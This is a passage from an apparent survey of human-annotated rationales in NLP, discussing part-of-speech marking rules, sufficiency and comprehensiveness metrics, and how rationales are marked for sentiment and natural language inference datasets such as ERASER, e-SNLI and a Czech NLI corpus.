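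If an annotator marks "not funny" and "never land", and a program then deletes every word outside the four classes, the rationale stays intact under Penn Treebank tags. Under Universal Dependencies tags, it becomes "funny" and "never land", and "funny" now supports the wrong label. The F1 between the two versions is 6/7, or about 0.86. The two GLUE-X annotators agreed at roughly that level, but here both versions come from the same person's marks.

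The schemes also treat "is" differently. Santorini counts all forms of "be", "do" and "have" as verbs, so an annotator could mark them. Version 2 of Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* makes "is" an auxiliary, even when it only links "film" to "funny". A program that splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't" would keep both halves under Santorini's scheme and delete both under Universal Dependencies.

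By a rough count, an older release of the English Universal Dependencies data recorded 2,588 cases of a negative word attached to the word it negates. Of these, 1,658 were particles attached to verbs or adjectives, and 304 were determiners attached to nouns. A filter based on Universal Dependencies tags would delete both groups, about three quarters of the total. A filter based on Penn Treebank tags would delete the determiners but keep the particles, which the Penn Treebank tags as adverbs. The count does not include "without".

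Naming the tag set does not fully settle which words each part of speech covers. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for one small English collection lists 56 negative words as particles and 34 as adverbs, with "not" in both groups. The project's English collections carry both its own tags and Penn Treebank tags, but *UD for English* notes that there is no simple conversion between them.

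The GLUE-X annotators may still have marked "not". Yang and colleagues report that all their annotators had a degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country, so they probably followed ordinary school grammar, in which "not" is an adverb. The requirement of complete meaning gave them another reason to include it. "Not" is more likely to be left out when someone copies the rule and has a program enforce it.

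### Why the rule suits sentence pairs badly

Yang and colleagues applied the rule only to sentiment. For natural language inference they used e-SNLI, an existing dataset of human explanations for sentence pairs. This was fortunate, because the words that decide an inference label often belong to the excluded classes, as in these invented pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
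| Two dogs are running. | Three dogs are running. | contradiction | number |
| Some dogs are wet. | All dogs are wet. | neutral | determiner |
| A cat is sitting on a table. | A cat is sitting under a table. | contradiction | preposition |

The first and third labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene. In every pair, the premise and hypothesis contain the same content words. An annotator who could mark only those words could not show why the label is not entailment.

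The rule would cause fewer problems for other pairs. If one sentence has dogs running through a field and the other has them sitting on a couch, the verbs and nouns are enough to show the contradiction. But the rule would split up the quantifiers, the words that indicate how many things a sentence is about. Santorini classes "most" in "most apples" as an adjective and "all" in "all roads" as a determiner, so an annotator could mark "most" but not "all". Universal Dependencies' *DET* also classes "many", "few" and "several" as determiners. These grammatical distinctions have no bearing on whether a word is the reason for a label.

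### Which words people and models select

If people may mark any word, the mix of word classes depends partly on the tool, as Sullivan's experiment showed. The mix also varies between models. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) examined attention, the weights a network gives to positions in a text when combining them to reach an answer. An ordinary LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time, gave punctuation 28.6% of its attention in Yelp reviews and 34.0% in Amazon reviews. A modified version gave it only 3.1% and 13.8%. Across four sentiment datasets, the modified version also gave adjectives 49% more attention on average than the ordinary one.

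People would not mark a full stop as a reason for disliking a restaurant, but an LSTM's internal state at a full stop also contains information about the words before it, so attention to the full stop does not mean that the punctuation decided the label. When human judges compared the two networks' attention on Yelp, they preferred the modified version 72% of the time. This suggests that the choice of word classes affects how plausible an explanation seems, but not that the modified network's attention is more faithful.

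Wagner and Foster made a closer comparison on a task in which the classifier must classify the opinion a sentence expresses about one topic. For example, "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired" is positive about the location and negative about the service. The sentences came from restaurant and laptop reviews. Annotators in an earlier project had marked the words expressing the opinion about each topic, and Wagner and Foster used these marks as human rationales.

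Wagner and Foster trained twelve classifiers from the language model BERT and extracted model rationales with two methods. LIME hides many random selections of words and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. The gradient method calculates how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. They kept the highest-scoring quarter, half or three quarters of the words in each sentence.

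With half the words kept, both people and classifiers often selected "great", "love" and "best", as well as "not" and "n't". The model rationales also contained words the annotators left out, including "but", "and", forms of "be", and topic words such as "food", "service" and "laptop". The topic words were more frequent with the gradient method than with LIME. Wagner and Foster suggest that a classifier may need them to find the relevant opinion. Annotators also have to find it, but they do not mark the words that helped them.

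The evidence for this pattern is word clouds, in which more frequent words appear larger. Reviews mention food and service so often that we would expect these words to be prominent in almost any large selection. The fixed length of the model rationales adds to the problem, because only about a quarter of the human rationales covered half the sentence or more. A model rationale of that length will usually include words beyond the opinion.

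This probably explains much of the poor overlap. At best, the model rationales barely beat the F1 of 0.61 from selecting every word. When Wagner and Foster instead chose the rationale length that best matched the human rationale for each sentence, F1 rose to 0.81 for the gradient method and 0.84 for LIME. Those scores overstate how well the methods perform, because choosing the length this way requires knowing the human rationale.

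Still, the words that people left unmarked were not all useless to a classifier. Wagner and Foster hid different parts of the sentences and trained new classifiers on what remained:

| Words the classifier could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 84.6% |
| Only the opinion about the topic in question | 90.1% |
| Only the opinions, including those about other topics | 87.5% |
| Everything except the opinion about the topic in question | 78.1% |
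| Everything except all the opinions | 72.8% |
| No words of the sentence | 69.3% |

The human rationales worked better than the whole sentence, partly because the annotators had picked out the relevant opinion. Without that opinion, classifiers could still use opinions about other topics, which often agreed with it. Hiding the quarter of words that LIME ranked highest lowered accuracy to 69.3%, the same as hiding the whole sentence. LIME had therefore found most of the useful information, even though its selections often differed from the human ones.

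The GLUE-X rule would keep the topic words in such a comparison, since "food" and "service" are nouns, and would remove "but" and "and". Wagner and Foster instead let the human rationales keep their function words but ignored those words when calculating F1. Otherwise, the models would have scored lower because their rationales differed in form. About 82% of the human rationales were a single unbroken stretch of text, function words included, while more than half of the model rationales at half length were in four or more pieces. Wagner and Foster suggest that a program could make model rationales more readable by adding the function words that lie between two selected content words.

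If researchers filter out function words during scoring instead of forbidding annotators to mark them, they keep the original marks. They can then calculate the overlap with and without function words, or make an exception for "not", "no" and "without", which they couldn't do if annotators had never been allowed to mark those words.

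## How much must be marked: complete phrases, sufficient evidence and all the evidence

A rationale can be incomplete because a word is missing from a phrase or because a whole reason is missing. Researchers ask for "complete" rationales in at least three senses. A mark is a complete phrase if it includes every word its meaning depends on. A rationale is sufficient if the label can be decided from the marked words alone. It is exhaustive if it marks all the evidence for the label. For the example sentence, these markings just meet each requirement:

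| Requirement | This | film | is | not | funny | and | the | jokes | never | land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exhaustive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Never land" is a complete phrase, but someone who saw only those two words might think they described an aircraft. "Not funny" is enough to call the review negative, although it leaves out the complaint about the jokes.

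Marking the whole sentence would meet all three requirements, so researchers usually also want rationales to be short. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which is about programs that select rationales, calls this compactness, which limits both how many words are selected and how many separate pieces they form.

### Complete phrases

The GLUE-X annotators had to mark phrases with "complete semantic information", a term Yang and colleagues do not explain further. *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same wording and part-of-speech rule, and two people worked on both papers. In its example, annotators had to mark both words of "not great" instead of just "not".

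The part-of-speech rule can prevent annotators from marking a complete phrase, as with "no charm". In "far from funny", they cannot mark the preposition "from". Lu and colleagues also allowed at most three consecutive words per mark, so annotators could not mark all of "not the least bit funny" in a single mark. Its last three words, "least bit funny", support the wrong label on their own.

A rule about phrases leaves open how many reasons annotators should mark. Lu and colleagues encouraged them to mark as many as possible, and they marked 5,073 phrases in 855 film reviews, or about six per review. But the researchers worried that annotators would mark too much to earn more, so they sent back reviews that contained incorrect marks (10.6% of the negative reviews and 7.6% of the positive ones). If annotators can have work rejected for wrong marks but not for missing ones, they have a reason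 to stop before they have marked every phrase they could.

### Collecting all the evidence for film reviews

Zaidan's annotators did not have to mark all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues collected new rationales for the 200 film reviews in the ERASER test set. They hired two fluent English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork at $8.50 an hour. Each first annotated six reviews, which the researchers compared with their own annotations. The annotators spent an average of five minutes on each review. At the speeds measured in 2007, the two students would have taken about 100 and 120 seconds to label a review and mark reasons.

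The benchmark's statistics show how much the marking changed. They cover validation data, which researchers use to tune a model before the final test:

| | Original marks | Exhaustive marks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 150 | 50 |
| Share of text marked | 7.45% | 19.10% |
| Marked passages per review | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| Tokens per passage | 6.6 | 12.8 |

The marked share is about two and a half times as large, but only part of the increase comes from additional passages. The passages are also nearly twice as long, so the new annotators may have included more context around reasons the original annotator also marked. The comparison is rough because the two columns differ in both reviews and annotators.

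DeYoung and colleagues did the same for part of a dataset of medical trial reports. Doctors needed 31 minutes per article, and the share of text marked rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. Herrewijnen and colleagues found very few studies that explicitly ask for exhaustive rationales.

### What missing evidence does to a model's score

Suppose the human rationale for the example sentence is only "not funny". A model that selects "not funny" and "never land" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that selects only "never land" has an F1 of 0. If the annotator had marked both phrases, the first model's F1 would have been 1 and the second's 0.67.

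In a full review the effect can be larger. The film reviews average 774 tokens, so the original share of 7.45% corresponds to about 58 marked tokens and the exhaustive share to about 148, assumed here to include the 58. A model that selects exactly the 148 tokens of valid evidence has a precision of 58/148, or 0.39, and an F1 of 0.56 against the original marks. If a model selects 58 of the 148 at random, about 23 will match the original marks on average, for an F1 of 0.39, even though all 58 are valid evidence.

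When the human reference marks only some of the evidence, recall is fairer than precision because it does not penalise extra evidence, but a model can raise its recall by selecting everything. When the reference is exhaustive and the model selects only a few words, Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend precision. F1 is easy to interpret only when the human and model rationales are meant to be equally complete.

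### Separate sets of reasons

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, tried to meet all the requirements at once, defining them in terms of human judgement. A rationale is sufficient if people can choose the right label from it alone, and compact if removing any word would change that choice or make it difficult. It is comprehensive (their word for exhaustive) if the unmarked words do not imply the label.

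These criteria conflict when a text contains several reasons. A rationale with both "not funny" and "jokes never land" isn't compact, because either phrase alone would be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence first and then divide it into sets. Each set had to be sufficient and compact, and the sets together had to be comprehensive. The example would have two sets, one for each phrase. The English sentiment texts averaged 2.1 sets, which together covered 20.1% of the words.

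Two language students annotated the texts for each task, and three senior annotators scored the results. They scored sufficiency and comprehensiveness on three-point scales and compactness on a four-point scale. A rationale went back for correction unless it averaged at least 3.0 (the maximum) for sufficiency, 3.6 for compactness and 2.6 for comprehensiveness.

They compare a model's rationale with whichever set gives the highest F1, so a model that finds only "jokes never land" gets full credit. A model that finds both phrases selects five words, but the better-matching set contains only three of them, so its precision is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. Scoring against the best set therefore penalises models that give all the good reasons rather than just one.

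### Replacing the reader with a classifier

Two measures in the ERASER benchmark resemble these requirements but test them on a classifier. Let x be the text, r the rationale, and p the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicted for the full text.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the rationale is removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, and should be small, so a low sufficiency score confusingly means that the rationale is sufficient. Either score can be negative if removing words makes the classifier more confident.

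Suppose a classifier gives the example sentence a 0.95 probability of being negative, and the rationale is "not funny". If the probability is 0.80 with the rationale removed ("This film is and the jokes never land"), comprehensiveness is 0.15. If it is 0.90 for "not funny" alone, sufficiency is 0.05. The rationale is nearly sufficient but not comprehensive, because the classifier can still use "the jokes never land".

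DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two scores to test whether a model's own rationales are faithful. Applied to a human rationale, the scores measure whether the classifier depends on the words a person marked, not whether the person marked enough for a reader.

### Human rationales on six datasets

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested human rationales with these measures. If people's rationales are the gold standard for model explanations, one would expect them to do well. The study covered six datasets:

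| Dataset | Task | Words per text | Share marked | Meant to be exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 52 | 19.1% | yes |
| SST | sentiment of film-review snippets | 19 | 34.6% | yes |
| Movie | sentiment of Zaidan's film reviews | 774 | 11.3% | no |
| MultiRC | whether an answer about a text is true | 322 | 22.9% | yes |
| FEVER | whether a text supports a claim | 321 | 24.0% | no |
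| E-SNLI | natural language inference | 21 | 25.2% | yes |

The last column shows what Carton and colleagues expected of each dataset, based on how it was made. These expectations are open to dispute, since Wang and colleagues list e-SNLI as compact but neither sufficient nor comprehensive. For SST, people rated the sentiment of every phrase in a sentence, and a program kept the phrases with stronger ratings than any of their parts, so people did not mark the rationales directly.

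Carton and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset: two older statistical methods (logistic regression and random forests), an LSTM, and the pretrained language model RoBERTa. They counted negative drops as zero and subtracted the sufficiency drop from 1, so that higher is better for both measures. In the example above, sufficiency becomes 0.95 and comprehensiveness stays at 0.15.

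RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the older methods on five of the six datasets. On E-SNLI, their sufficiency for RoBERTa was 0.77. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the older methods. Comprehensiveness was not very closely related to the instructions given to annotators. For example, Movie had the second-highest comprehensiveness, after E-SNLI, although nobody had asked its annotators to mark all the evidence.

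RoBERTa's sufficiency was similar across labels in most datasets, but comprehensiveness varied widely. In WikiAttack, the extreme case, annotators marked about 35% of the words in comments with an attack and less than 5% in the others, where there was usually nothing to mark. Sufficiency was still higher for comments without an attack, because RoBERTa had learned to predict "no attack" when given no text and could make the same prediction from an empty rationale.

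Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the null difference, which is the drop in the classifier's probability when the full text is replaced with empty input. If the classifier in the example gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 for empty input, the null difference is 0.45, which is normally the largest drop that removing words would cause. Keeping only "not funny" lowers the probability by 0.05, so normalised sufficiency is (0.45 − 0.05)/0.45, or 0.89. Removing "not funny" lowers it by 0.15, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.15/0.45, or 0.33.

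After this correction, the rationales for comments without an attack were barely more informative than no text. On FEVER, the gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims mostly disappeared, so it had probably come from the classifier's default answer. The gap remained on Movie and MultiRC, where comprehensiveness was higher for negative reviews and false answers. The correction also removed the general advantage that weaker classifiers had in sufficiency because they were never very confident and so had little confidence to lose.

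*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) still uses the normalised scores, applying them to model rationales for cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In the 2020 study, however, RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, while both scores kept changing on some datasets. The same human marks can therefore receive different scores from two equally accurate versions of the same classifier.

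A drop in probability need not change the predicted label, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. They compared three versions of RoBERTa: one trained and tested on full texts, one trained on full texts but tested on rationales alone, and one trained and tested on rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, at least one of the versions tested on rationales was more accurate than the version tested on full texts. By this measure, the human rationales were good on FEVER, MultiRC and Movie, mixed on E-SNLI, and poor on SST and WikiAttack. MultiRC and SST had almost the same sufficiency, about 0.85, but keeping only the rationale raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST.

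Carton and colleagues removed a growing random share of the words from each rationale, left those words in the text, and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On Movie, SST and WikiAttack, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast. This suggests that the marked words are redundant, since the words still marked and the words no longer marked can each support the label on their own. On E-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell fast and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, as expected if the marked words support the label only in combination. An annotator who misses one reason in a film review therefore leaves usable evidence in the unmarked text, but half of a contradiction between two sentences is often not useful evidence by itself.

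### Do people mark too little, or do classifiers handle fragments badly?

Scores may be low because annotators left out evidence or because the classifier responds badly to cut-up text, which looks unlike its training data. Carton and colleagues give examples of both.

A FEVER claim says that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997, and the text gives the date as July 1, 1997. The human rationale left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. The annotator of a Wikipedia comment marked only one of its two insults, and comprehensiveness was 0.001. In an E-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" down on it in the other. The annotator marked both words, which is enough for a person to see the contradiction, but sufficiency was still 0.002.

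Retraining a classifier on rationales can help show whether it does badly on them because they lack information or because fragments are unfamiliar input. A retrained classifier has already seen fragments, so if it still does badly, the information is probably missing. Retraining raised accuracy on rationales for four of the six datasets, significantly so for E-SNLI, which suggests that unfamiliar input was part of the problem. The E-SNLI gain is weaker evidence, however, because the marks themselves can give away the label. In neutral pairs, annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis, so a classifier could learn to answer "neutral" whenever no premise words appear. Carton and colleagues suspect that uneven marking contributed to the unusual E-SNLI result.

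A follow-up study, *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), concluded that human rationales vary in whether they give a model enough information for its prediction, which supports the view that some marks are inadequate. This variation is easy to miss in an average over a whole dataset.

Later results suggest that low sufficiency scores are due more to the classifier than to incomplete marking. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* calculated the sufficiency of the same human rationales for four pretrained models. BERT tended to lose confidence when it received only the rationale, while the newer ModernBERT tended to gain confidence. If the annotators had simply marked too little, both models would probably have lost confidence. The paper concludes that sufficiency mainly measures the effect of the unmarked words, which can also work against the label. In one film-review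 snippet, "the greatest family-oriented" alone gave a higher probability of a positive label than the full text. Scores were similar whether the unmarked words were deleted or replaced with a placeholder, so the result does not depend on the choice between these methods, though neither leaves a normal sentence.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is especially useful here because senior annotators checked that its rationales were sufficient and comprehensive. The table gives classifiers' accuracy on the benchmark's English sentiment texts.

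| Classifier | Full text | Marked words only | Unmarked words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.2% | 86.2% | 60.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 93.8% | 92.4% | 70.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.4% | 91.5% | 74.4% |

The RoBERTa models are nearly as accurate on the marked words as on the full text, and the LSTM is more accurate on the marked words, so it is hard to argue that classifiers generally can't handle fragments. The last column is more surprising. According to the annotators, the unmarked words should not imply any label, yet the larger RoBERTa model predicted the right label from them about three times in four. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy on unmarked words as about 50%, which fits their Chinese data but not these texts. They also warn that removing words damages the input in ways that are hard to control, and that a sentiment classifier must output "positive" or "negative" even when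 no opinion is left.

Being forced to answer would explain accuracy near 50%, but not 74%. Some of the difference may come from evidence that the annotators overlooked. Much of it probably comes from words and punctuation that correlate with a label but aren't a reason for it, like the "still" and the question marks that helped Pang and colleagues classify film reviews in 2002. Annotators are right to leave these unmarked, but doing so lowers comprehensiveness.

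The problem also occurs outside reviews. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), a study of reports on cancer patients, found that human rationales were about as sufficient as in earlier work on other subjects, but less comprehensive. A low comprehensiveness score is therefore poor evidence that annotators were careless. Low sufficiency is a more serious warning, especially if it persists after retraining. The direct test is to show new readers only the marked words and ask them for the label. Wang's senior annotators did something similar, but they also had to judge whether any evidence was missing, which requires the full text. Someone who has read the whole review can't easily tell how much the marked words convey on their own.

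## How rationales are marked for sentence pairs in natural language inference

In a film review, "not funny" is by itself a reason for the negative label. In natural language inference (NLI), a reason usually connects something in the premise with something in the hypothesis. An annotator who marks words can record the relevant words in each sentence, but not how they are related.

### What separate marks leave out

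*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that lists "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors" as its reasons. The list doesn't show whether the model paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors", or whether it learned that a woman is a person or, wrongly, that a person is a woman.

The direction of inference can change the label. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) asked twelve students whether a dog that is sprinting in the water is running in the water, and all twelve chose entailment. When the sentences were swapped, only a quarter chose entailment and the rest chose neutral, since a running dog need not be sprinting. An annotator would presumably mark "sprinting" and "running" in both cases.

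Even in one direction, the same words can support all three labels. Three of the students judged the premise "A man is talking on the phone" with the hypothesis "A man is making a phone call". One chose entailment, thinking that talking on the phone implies a call. Another chose neutral because the man might not have started the call. The third chose contradiction, thinking that nobody can be making a call while already talking. The students wrote their reasons, but if they had marked words instead, their marks would probably have been nearly identical.

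### The e-SNLI procedure

The e-SNLI dataset adds human explanations to the sentence pairs that Bowman and colleagues collected. Camburu and colleagues mainly wanted free-text explanations, and had Mechanical Turk workers mark words first to get better ones. The workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label, marked the words they considered essential for the label, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of the marked words in the same spelling. Requiring all of them might have led to ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to include unmarked words, because Camburu and colleagues thought a correct explanation had to state a link between the marked ones.

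A program in the browser enforced these rules, along with others that depended on the label. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), fills in some details:

| Label | Marks in the premise | Marks in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one word | encouraged but not required |
| Contradiction | at least one word | at least one word |
| Neutral | not allowed | at least one word |

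The instructions told workers to focus on what was not obvious and to ignore parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. So if both sentences are about two dogs, workers can leave "dogs" unmarked, even though a reader needs the word to see that the sentences are about the same animals.

How much workers had to explain also depended on the label. For entailment, they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise. For neutral and contradiction, one reason was enough. This is logical, because a hypothesis is entailed only if every part of it is, while a single conflict is enough for a contradiction. Rationales for those two labels therefore need not be exhaustive, although Carton and colleagues expected them to be.

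The 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each. The standard deviation was 403, so a small number of people must have written a great many, and their habits strongly influence the data. Each training pair has one annotation and each validation and test pair has three, so only the validation and test pairs show how much annotators differ.

Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. The entailment rate was highest partly because workers often gave only one of several required reasons, which earned partial credit. The researchers also searched the whole dataset for uninformative templates, such as repeating both sentences with "implies" in between. They found matches in 11% of explanations and had those annotated again.

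These checks covered only the written explanations, so the 9.62% does not measure errors in the marked words. An explanation can be good even if the words were marked carelessly, as long as it uses at least half of them. Camburu and colleagues suggested at the end of their paper that the marks could be used to evaluate model explanations, but they had designed the marking rules to help people write explanations.

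### A contradiction, step by step

One of the paper's examples has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Suppose the worker marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". This satisfies the rule for contradictions because each sentence has a mark. The explanation uses all the marked words, though only half are required, and adds unmarked ones such as "implies using hands". As in the earlier race dog example, the added words express reasoning that marks could not.

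The missing link also affects scoring. Counting "empty-handed" as one token, the human rationale has four tokens. Here is how two other rationales compare with it:

| Rationale | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "holds a stick" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| "stick" and "empty-handed" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The second rationale identifies the conflict. The first contains only one side of it but scores higher because it shares more words with the human rationale.

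### How the neutral rule builds the label into the marks

Camburu and colleagues barred workers from marking the premise in neutral pairs, to emphasise that the two sentences have different roles and to stop workers from confusing them. This is a reasonable check on workers, but a side effect is that a pair with no marks in the premise must be neutral. A pair with marks only in the premise must be entailment, because no other label allows this. If both sentences have marks, the label could be entailment or contradiction. This may be why Carton and colleagues found that sufficiency differed significantly between labels in e-SNLI, but not in most of their other datasets.

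The rule also excludes words that the workers' own explanations rely on. In another of the paper's examples, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her. The hypothesis, "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing", is labeled neutral. The worker's explanation was "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", but the worker could not mark "child" or "woman", which come from the premise.

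Suppose the human rationale is "mother" and "daughter". A model that makes both comparisons and selects "child", "woman", "mother" and "daughter" has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A model that selects only "mother" and "daughter" has an F1 of 1, even if it never used the premise.

Models can often label this data correctly without reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed that a simple classifier could get about 67% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone, because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their choice of words. Camburu and colleagues tested whether a model could also write correct explanations from the hypothesis alone. Their network got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 of its 100 explanations were correct. The marked words in neutral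 pairs can't be used to detect models that ignore the premise, because a model can find all of them without reading it.

Researchers can also build the rule into a model. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, used a model's attention weights to select words. During training, one of the penalties they added for each pair was

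(highest premise weight − t)² + (highest hypothesis weight − 1)²

where t is 1 for entailment and contradiction, and 0 for neutral. In neutral pairs, the penalty therefore discourages the model from concentrating on any word of the premise. Thorne and colleagues took this directly from the e-SNLI rule. It may help a model match the human marks, but it is a strange thing to teach a model about inference, since nobody can tell that a hypothesis is neutral without checking it against the premise.

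Thorne and colleagues calculated the precision of selecting every word, which equals the share of words that people marked. It was 18.5% in the premise and 35.2% in the hypothesis. Neutral pairs are about a third of the data and have no marked premise words, so the premise share in the other pairs must be around 28%. Much of the apparent preference for the hypothesis therefore comes from the rule that annotators mark only the hypothesis in neutral pairs. Anyone who uses e-SNLI to evaluate a model could avoid most of this distortion by ignoring premise words in neutral pairs, or at least by reporting results for each label separately.

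### Linking the marks

In a Czech project based on the same sentence pairs, annotators also record how the marked words are connected. They work on machine translations of the pairs, following the manual on Masaryk University's *Natural Language Inference* page. They first discard pairs that make no sense in Czech. Then they choose a label, mark the relevant words, and link a mark in the premise to one in the hypothesis with a named relation. They do not see the original English label, so they justify their own choice (Víta and Nevěřilová, 2024, *Czech Natural Language Inference Dataset with Explanations*).

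The manual's worked examples include these, in English translation:

| Marked in the premise | Marked in the hypothesis | Relation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "xylophone" | "instrument" | generalization | entailment |
| "is suspended" | "is walking" | exclusion | contradiction |
| "meet" | "will feed" | independence | neutral |
| nothing | "with his dog" | none | neutral |
| "the left horse" | nothing | none | entailment |

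The third example would break the e-SNLI rule. Two ladies meet three donkeys in the premise and go to feed them in the hypothesis, and the annotator marks both verbs to show that meeting the donkeys does not imply feeding them. In the fourth, nothing in the premise corresponds to the dog in the hypothesis, so the annotator has nothing to link it to. In the last example, the hypothesis that there is more than one horse follows from "the left horse" in the premise, since nobody would describe a lone horse that way. The manual also allows for pairs with no suitable words to mark, whereas e-SNLI always required a mark.

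The rule for neutral pairs in Masaryk University's earlier version of the manual was closer to e-SNLI's. Annotators had to mark the new information in the hypothesis "with no relation to the premise", although the same page also mentioned a relation for neutral pairs. The later version drops that sentence and adds the worked examples.

Camburu and colleagues were right to worry that people would confuse the two sentences. The Czech manual calls a pair neutral if the *premise* names something more specifically, which would make the xylophone example neutral instead of an entailment. "Premise" is presumably a mistake for "hypothesis". The sample record that Víta and Nevěřilová publish also swaps the two, listing "mother", which comes from the premise, as the hypothesis mark and "person" as the premise mark. This would be a minor slip if the marks were unlinked, but here they are linked, so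 "mother" appears to be a generalization of "person".

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Czech SNLI* gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 between two students who annotated the same 1,499 pairs. This kappa measures agreement on the labels only, so it doesn't show whether the students marked the same words or chose the same relations.

Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, use a stricter version of the same idea. Three professional annotators see each pair with its label and link phrases across the two sentences as synonyms, as antonyms, or as a general term and a more specific one. They link the longest phrases they can match first, then single words where possible. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "two women" to "two men" and "are running" to "are walking", then "women" to "men" and "running" to "walking".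 Words with no match in the other sentence go in a separate category.

Each label requires certain links. A contradiction needs at least one pair of antonyms. In an entailment, every part of the hypothesis must have a synonym or something more specific in the premise, as when "a French dinner" supports "a dinner". A neutral pair needs a phrase in the hypothesis that is more specific than its counterpart in the premise, or that has no counterpart there. These links also reveal the label, since annotators may use antonyms only in contradictions. But the premise can contribute to the reason for a neutral label.

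Marking links takes a lot of work. Ray Choudhury and colleagues annotated 3,865 of these NLI pairs, less than 1% of the number in e-SNLI, and sent back annotations that broke the rules. Links also can't express every part of the reasoning. An annotator could link "holds a stick" to "empty-handed" as an antonym or an exclusion, but couldn't record the fact about hands that makes them incompatible.

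### One label, different reasons

Annotators who agree on a label may still have different reasons for it, which Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe call within-label variation. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), they asked at least ten people per pair to choose one or more labels, explain them in writing and mark the relevant words. By "ecologically valid" they mean that people explain labels they chose themselves, unlike in e-SNLI.

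In one pair, the speaker of the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two people chose contradiction. One assumed both sentences were about the same season, so winter ruled out summer. The other reasoned that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. Both could sensibly mark "winter" and "summer", though the second might also mark "dead". A third chose neutral, since someone can complain about the cold in winter and the heat in summer.

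People can also choose the same label for different reasons, and so mark different words. In another hypothesis, a commentator has a very large following among pundits because of his views on air strikes. Two people chose neutral, but one mainly doubted the size of the following and the other doubted the cause. If each marked only the words they doubted, their rationales might not overlap.

Jiang and colleagues found within-label variation in about 13% of their 122 pairs. *LiTEx* (2025), by Hong, Chen and colleagues, reports a much higher figure for e-SNLI. It sorts written explanations into eight kinds of reason, such as a difference in word meaning, a logical conflict, information that the premise does not mention, or knowledge of how the world usually works. Of 1,002 pairs with three explanations each, 613 (61%) had more than one kind:

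| Label | Pairs | More than one kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 345 | 78% |
| Neutral | 327 | 48% |
| Contradiction | 330 | 57% |

The gap between 13% and 61% comes mostly from how a difference between explanations is defined. Jiang and colleagues counted only very different explanations, meaning those that concerned different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. The categories in *LiTEx* can separate explanations that are nearly the same. For example, for a person standing with a pile of coconuts, one worker wrote that "with" the pile implies "near" it, which counts as word meaning. Another wrote that someone who is with the coconuts is near them, which counts as world knowledge.

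The 61% also includes some pairs in which a single worker gave two kinds of reason, because the researchers split long explanations. But splitting added only 102 explanations, so different workers must have given different kinds of reason for at least 511 pairs, or 51%.

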